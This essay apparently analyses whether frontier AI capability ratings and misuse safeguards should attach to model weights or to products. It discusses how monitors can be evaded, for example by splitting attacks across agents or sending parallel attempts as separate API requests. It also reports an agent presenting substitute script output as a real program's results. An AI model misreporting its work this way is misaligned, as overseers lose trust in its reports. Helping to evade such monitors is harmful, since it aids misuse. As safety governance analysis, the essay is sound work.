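The disputed cases therefore mostly involve models that share a name or a family but not their exact weights. OpenAI has treated such models inconsistently. In September 2025, it carried GPT-5's High rating in biology over to GPT-5-Codex, a coding model whose extra training emphasised human-like coding style, and switched on the safeguards it had built for GPT-5 and ChatGPT agent. GPT-5.3-Codex also received a High rating in biology, "like other recent models", along with a new High rating in cybersecurity. But gpt-5-main, which answered most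 questions under the GPT-5 name, did not get a High rating in biology.

Two releases can also deserve the same rating without having identical weights. OpenAI made GPT-5.5-Cyber more permissive for vetted security workers, but didn't intend the initial preview to be significantly more capable than GPT-5.5. The two have different weights but roughly the same ability. The same is true of the helpful-only versions that testers use, which OpenAI trains to stop refusing rather than to know more. A model-level rating makes most sense if it covers a set of weights and any variants that differ mainly in what they refuse.

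### The argument for designating products

The case for attaching designations to products has three premises:

1. Capability thresholds describe what people can do with a system.
2. Tools and extra computation change what people can do with the same weights.
3. Monitors and other safeguards against misuse act on the traffic of particular products.

If all three are true, it seems natural to rate the thing that people actually use, and to attach the safeguards to it.

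The frameworks partly support the premise about thresholds. OpenAI writes that its thresholds describe "things an AI system might be able to help someone do" or might do on its own. It gives the example of biology tests that measure both the information a system provides and its ability to use relevant tools, such as by ordering materials online. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework refers to the risk from "frontier AI models or systems", but defines its thresholds by the capabilities that "a model must possess". Both companies use "model" and "system" without making clear which they mean.

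Safety engineers in older industries would probably assign risk designations to the system rather than the model. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes how engineers traditionally assess a system in its context of use. For a self-driving car, that includes the road layout, speed limits and weather. The paper calls this "downstream" safety, in contrast to "upstream" work on frontier AI, which typically looks at what a model might do across all applications. The comparison is limited because the developer of a general-purpose chatbot has much less control over context than a carmaker does. A carmaker can stop its car from driving outside the approved area, but a general-purpose chatbot will accept almost any question.

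*AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 AI Snake Oil essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known argument against treating safety as a property of the model. In one of their examples, a phishing email may be an ordinary message asking someone to open a link. The harm is in the linked page, which the model has no access to, so a company would have to stop the model from writing emails at all to stop it from writing phishing emails. Similarly, most of what a bioterrorist would ask concerns ordinary biology, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests to never help a bioterrorist.

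Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse belong mostly outside the model, for example in email scanners. They admit exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. They also don't think training models to refuse is useless.

Parts of the essay are now dated. It said in 2024 that information about pathogens was easy to find and that the hard parts were in the laboratory. By August 2025, gpt-5-thinking was scoring well above human experts on SecureBio's questions about practical virology. Agents also weaken the phishing example. An agent that writes the email, builds the fake website and collects the passwords carries out the whole attack, so its model has far more context for a refusal than a chatbot did. But an attacker could still split the work among several agents.

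### What tools and computation add after training

The premise about tools and computation is well supported. Results in OpenAI's system cards show a model doing better after the company changed something other than its training:

| Model and test | Less help | More help |
|---|---|---|
| o3, short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 54% correct without the web | 95% correct with browsing |
| gpt-5-thinking, five simulated network attacks | Solved none alone | Solved two, infrequently, with a rough plan |
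| ChatGPT agent, the simplest network attack | No successes in 16 attempts | One success in 30 attempts |
| GPT-5.5, biochemistry questions | 32% in the standard setting | 39% with parallel computation |

The most dramatic result is for o3, whose score rose 41 percentage points with a browser. OpenAI reported the score without browsing in the GPT-5 card and the score with browsing in the ChatGPT agent card three weeks earlier. But SimpleQA's questions are about isolated facts, which search engines are good at finding, so a browser would probably add less on a laboratory problem.

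A test with too few attempts can miss an ability, as OpenAI's results on the simplest network attack suggest. OpenAI first gave ChatGPT agent 16 tries, and it failed every time. Three weeks later, in the GPT-5 card, OpenAI reported one success in 30 tries. If the true success rate was one in thirty, 16 attempts would all fail about 58% of the time. The agent may have had this ability during the first test, and an attacker who kept trying could have found it.

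Longer runs can matter as much as repeated ones. When Pattern Labs, an AI security company, tested gpt-5-thinking with 50 turns at each hacking challenge, the model solved 17 of the 18 easy challenges, 8 of the 14 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. Six months later, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation let GPT-5.3-Codex work for far longer. According to OpenAI, the model was still finding new results after more than 50 million tokens. The models and tasks differed, so running time doesn't explain all of the difference, but a rating based on 50 turns is weak evidence of what a product that can run for days can do.

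Extra tools don't always help. SecureBio asked ChatGPT agent to use a program for designing proteins. The agent couldn't install or run it, so it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the program's results. The agent also scored 91% on SimpleQA, slightly below o3 with browsing, although OpenAI thinks flaws in the answer key explain some of that. Because the gains are uneven, developers have to test a product with its own tools to know what it can do.

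### Monitors belong to products, but ratings may not

The premise about monitors is also mostly true, because a monitor protects only the traffic that a company sends through it. OpenAI divides its protections this way in the card for GPT-5.2-Codex, listing safety training as a "model-level" measure and sandboxing and network limits as "product-level" ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor see monitoring as a possible advantage of closed models, which people can use only through the company that runs them. A model has to answer or refuse each request as it arrives, whereas an investigator can review hundreds of requests from one account and perhaps the attack itself. In 2024 they complained that companies published too little to show how well monitoring worked. OpenAI has since published much more about its monitors, which have had mixed results.

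The argument shows that the *risk* from a model depends on the product, and that developers should choose safeguards with the product in mind. But it doesn't follow that the capability rating should also change from product to product. A kitchen knife is equally sharp in a locked drawer and on a table, but it is a danger to a toddler only on the table. Narayanan and Kapoor were writing about safety, and someone could accept everything they say while still rating capability by model.

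In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) argues roughly that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its deployment, and that telling them apart takes careful work. This position fits these cases better than a rule that assigns every measure to the same level.

### Full elicitation should give one rating

If OpenAI's testers follow its elicitation rule, they give a chat app and an agent built on the same weights the same browser and the same number of attempts. This removes most of the differences between the two products before the testers record a score, so both should get the same rating.

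Someone who favours separate ratings can reply that OpenAI also tells testers to account for the access outsiders will have. If an app has no browser, its users can't switch one on, so testing it with a browser measures a danger they don't pose.

This reply is fair as long as the product's limits hold, but companies often change those limits, and users find ways around them. Someone with a plain chat app can paste in search results or ask the same question a dozen times. A developer that rates the app separately needs evidence that these workarounds add little capability. METR asked for something similar when it assessed gpt-5-thinking for dangerous autonomy, and part of its confidence came from OpenAI's assurance that it knew of no elicitation techniques or internal tools that would drastically improve performance. A developer that gives a limited product a low rating would need to provide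 the same kind of assurance and renew it as techniques improved.

Refusals can also make one product seem less capable than another when it isn't. On OpenAI's questions about tacit knowledge in biology, GPT-5.2 Thinking refused or gave a deliberately limited answer 30% of the time, while GPT-5.2-Codex did so 0.1% of the time. OpenAI corrects for this by counting such answers as successes when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold.

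OpenAI has since chosen the stricter approach itself, by rating GPT-5.5 Instant in cybersecurity at an effort setting that ChatGPT didn't use. The objection therefore mostly succeeds, and a separate rating may be justified only where a limit is hard to get around and unlikely to change.

### API customers can add their own tools

A company that rates its chat app knows which tools the app has, but it doesn't know which tools an API customer will use. The customer can connect the model to a browser, a laboratory robot or a hundred copies of itself, and a rating for the API as sold would not account for these connections.

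But an API is also a product, and the developer still controls much of it. OpenAI held GPT-5.3-Codex back from the API at launch. OpenAI can also require identity checks, cut off accounts, and ask customers to label their end users. So a developer could keep rating each product separately and test the API with the best tools a customer might plausibly attach.

That would work, but it removes much of the reason for having separate ratings. To rate the API, the developer has to test the weights at close to full strength, which already shows what the model can do, so a lower rating for the chat app saves no testing. The lower rating would let the developer drop some safeguards on the chat app, but it could adjust those without giving the app a different rating.

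### Thieves take weights

Someone who steals a model's weights gets them without the product's monitor, account checks or limit on reasoning effort. The most dangerous version to steal may never have been in a product. In the ChatGPT agent system card, OpenAI says its extra security controls are meant to reduce the risk that someone steals a *helpful-only* version, which no public product offered.

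The natural response is to apply security controls to the weights and misuse safeguards to each product. Google's current framework does this, and OpenAI's requirements suggest a similar split. But a developer still needs a rating of the weights to decide how well to guard them. If it has rated only its products, the best it can do is use the highest of those ratings, which may be too low if it hasn't yet sold the model in its strongest form.

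A model-level rating doesn't guarantee good security either. *ChatGPT Agent*, a commentary on the July 2025 launch, argues that OpenAI's High security standard is so vague that a claim to meet it would be "basically unfalsifiable from the outside". The standard would be just as vague if OpenAI rated models instead of products.

### Danger before there is a product

Korzekwa (2023) argued in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* that many proposed AI policies fail to confront the realities of creating powerful AI safely. Product safety rules usually apply when a product goes on sale. By then, a company's staff may have been using a model for months, and someone may have stolen it.

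This objection is strongest for AI self-improvement. OpenAI defines High capability in that area as an effect equivalent to giving each of its researchers a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what they had in 2024. That effect occurs inside the company, whether or not customers use the model. The framework requires only security controls at that level, not monitoring of product traffic. A product-level designation would therefore have made little sense when OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra this rating.

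METR said the dangers it tested gpt-5-thinking for also apply to internal use and theft of the model. If it had found a serious danger, it said, the best time to act would already have passed by the time OpenAI gave it access.

A defender of product-level ratings could reply that a company's internal agents are products too. OpenAI's framework already covers significant agents that only its staff use. Such agents may have more tools and computation than anything the public gets, so a company that rated each product might rate its own research agent highest. This reply works for internal use but not for training, when nobody is using a product but the model could still attack an outside system or be stolen.

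METR addressed this by leaving a margin. It concluded that gpt-5-thinking was unlikely to be dangerous in the ways it tested, and that this would probably remain true after another improvement as large as the one from o3 to gpt-5-thinking. Such a finding covers a line of models for a while, including checkpoints that don't exist yet. OpenAI's controls on "Astra-class" models had a similar scope, though OpenAI introduced them in response to a warning rather than a reassuring result.

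### The developer chooses the label

A company that decides case by case what to designate also chooses what to leave out. OpenAI makes those choices harder to check by describing them inconsistently. Its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex describes a precaution applied to a launch, but Altman, as quoted by Fortune, called GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high'", which sounds like a finding about the model.

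Narayanan and Kapoor describe an incentive that makes this discretion more worrying. A developer that builds the best hacking system it can around its own model may learn that it is selling something dangerous and can't fully prevent the misuse, so it would be more comfortable not knowing. Product-level ratings make it easier to avoid finding out, because each limit on a product is a respectable reason to test it less thoroughly.

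Discretion is still useful because it lets companies act before they have proof. A rule requiring clear evidence would have left ChatGPT agent without a designation. A company that feared it could not remove a designation later might also wait longer to apply one.

Yet a company can act early and still be clear about what it has designated. Anthropic did so without a product label when it put Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 as a precaution. Model-level ratings also leave plenty of discretion. Mowshowitz, for example, complained that Anthropic hadn't defined its cutoff for CB-2. Under either system, it would help if each system card listed the models and surfaces a designation covers, the closely related ones it doesn't, and why they were left out.

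### Three rules applied to one set of weights

Suppose a developer uses one set of weights in three apps and has a test of dangerous ability on which 50 points counts as High. The weights score 30 in the chat app, 45 in an app with browsing, and 60 in a premium app that browses and makes several attempts in parallel. These numbers are invented.

The developer could rate each surface separately, or it could rate the weights by their highest score. If it rates the weights, it could apply the same safeguards to every surface or choose safeguards for each one.

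| | Rate each surface | Rate the weights, same safeguards everywhere | Rate the weights, vary the safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat app (30) | Not designated | High, with full monitoring | High, with refusal training and account checks |
| Browsing app (45) | Not designated | High, with full monitoring | High, with monitoring of the riskiest requests |
| Premium app (60) | High, with full monitoring | High, with full monitoring | High, with full monitoring |
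| Protection against theft | Only once the premium app exists | From the time of the rating | From the time of the rating |

Rating each product separately spares most users any inconvenience. If the chat app handles ten million conversations a day and full monitoring wrongly interrupts one in a thousand, exempting the chat app prevents 10,000 pointless interruptions a day. Separate ratings also help the public by showing that the plain chat app is much less dangerous than the premium one.

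But it depends heavily on the scores being right. If users find better techniques and every score rises by ten points, the browsing app goes from 45 to 55 and should have been High all along. Someone could also ask the browsing app the same question many times and pick the best answer, which might raise the score from 45 to 52. The order of the launches matters too. If the developer releases the chat and browsing apps in January and the premium app in June, no released product is over the threshold for five months, but a thief who takes the weights in March can run the model in parallel and score 60.

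Rating the weights and using the same safeguards everywhere solves all of these problems. The thief faces full security from the start, an attacker gains nothing by switching apps, and the rating would stay the same if the score were off by ten points. The drawback is the 10,000 interrupted conversations a day, nearly all on a product that scores 30. If those users complain enough, the developer may loosen its monitor, and because the same monitor runs everywhere, that would also weaken protection on the premium app.

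Rating the weights and varying the safeguards by product keeps security strong and the rating stable without treating every chat user like a user of the premium app. This is roughly how Anthropic handles Fable and Mythos, and how OpenAI handled GPT-6 Astra. It fits the if-then commitments well, since the model's capability triggers the commitment and the safeguards depend on how people can access the model.

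The weakness of this rule is that the developer still has to decide how much protection is enough for the chat and browsing apps. A careless developer can rate everything High and then give the browsing app almost no safeguards. The public would see a cautious rating and might not notice how weak the safeguards are. The developer therefore has to explain each reduction in safeguards, using test results for that app and making some allowance for users who work around its limits.

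Publishing all three scores would help outsiders check any of these rules. OpenAI made a good start by publishing curves for reasoning effort with GPT-5.6, but similar curves for tools and parallel attempts would have resolved many of the questions about the seven cases.

### Opening an API

Now suppose the developer keeps the three apps and also sells API access to the same weights, with no browser and one answer per request. As sold, the API scores 30, the same as the chat app. A customer then spends an afternoon connecting a browser and writing a program that sends each question twelve times and compares the answers. The resulting system replicates the premium app and scores 60.

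If the developer rates each surface as sold, without the tools that customers can add, it leaves the API undesignated, and anyone can use the API to avoid the premium app's monitor. If it tests the API with those tools, it rates the API as High and closes this loophole.

If the developer has already rated the weights and uses the same safeguards everywhere, the rating doesn't change, and the API gets full monitoring from its first day. The rating also stays the same if a customer builds better software than the developer's own and scores 70, unless there is a higher threshold between 60 and 70.

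A developer that varies its safeguards can keep the API's rating, but it can't give the API the chat app's light safeguards just because the two products score the same before customers add tools. It needs to assume that customers will add them and choose safeguards accordingly. In the premium app, the developer knows that twelve parallel attempts belong to a single question. Over the API, they may arrive as twelve ordinary requests, perhaps from several accounts, and a monitor that checks each one alone could miss the pattern. Until the developer can link such requests, it would be safer to delay the API or limit it to customers it has vetted.
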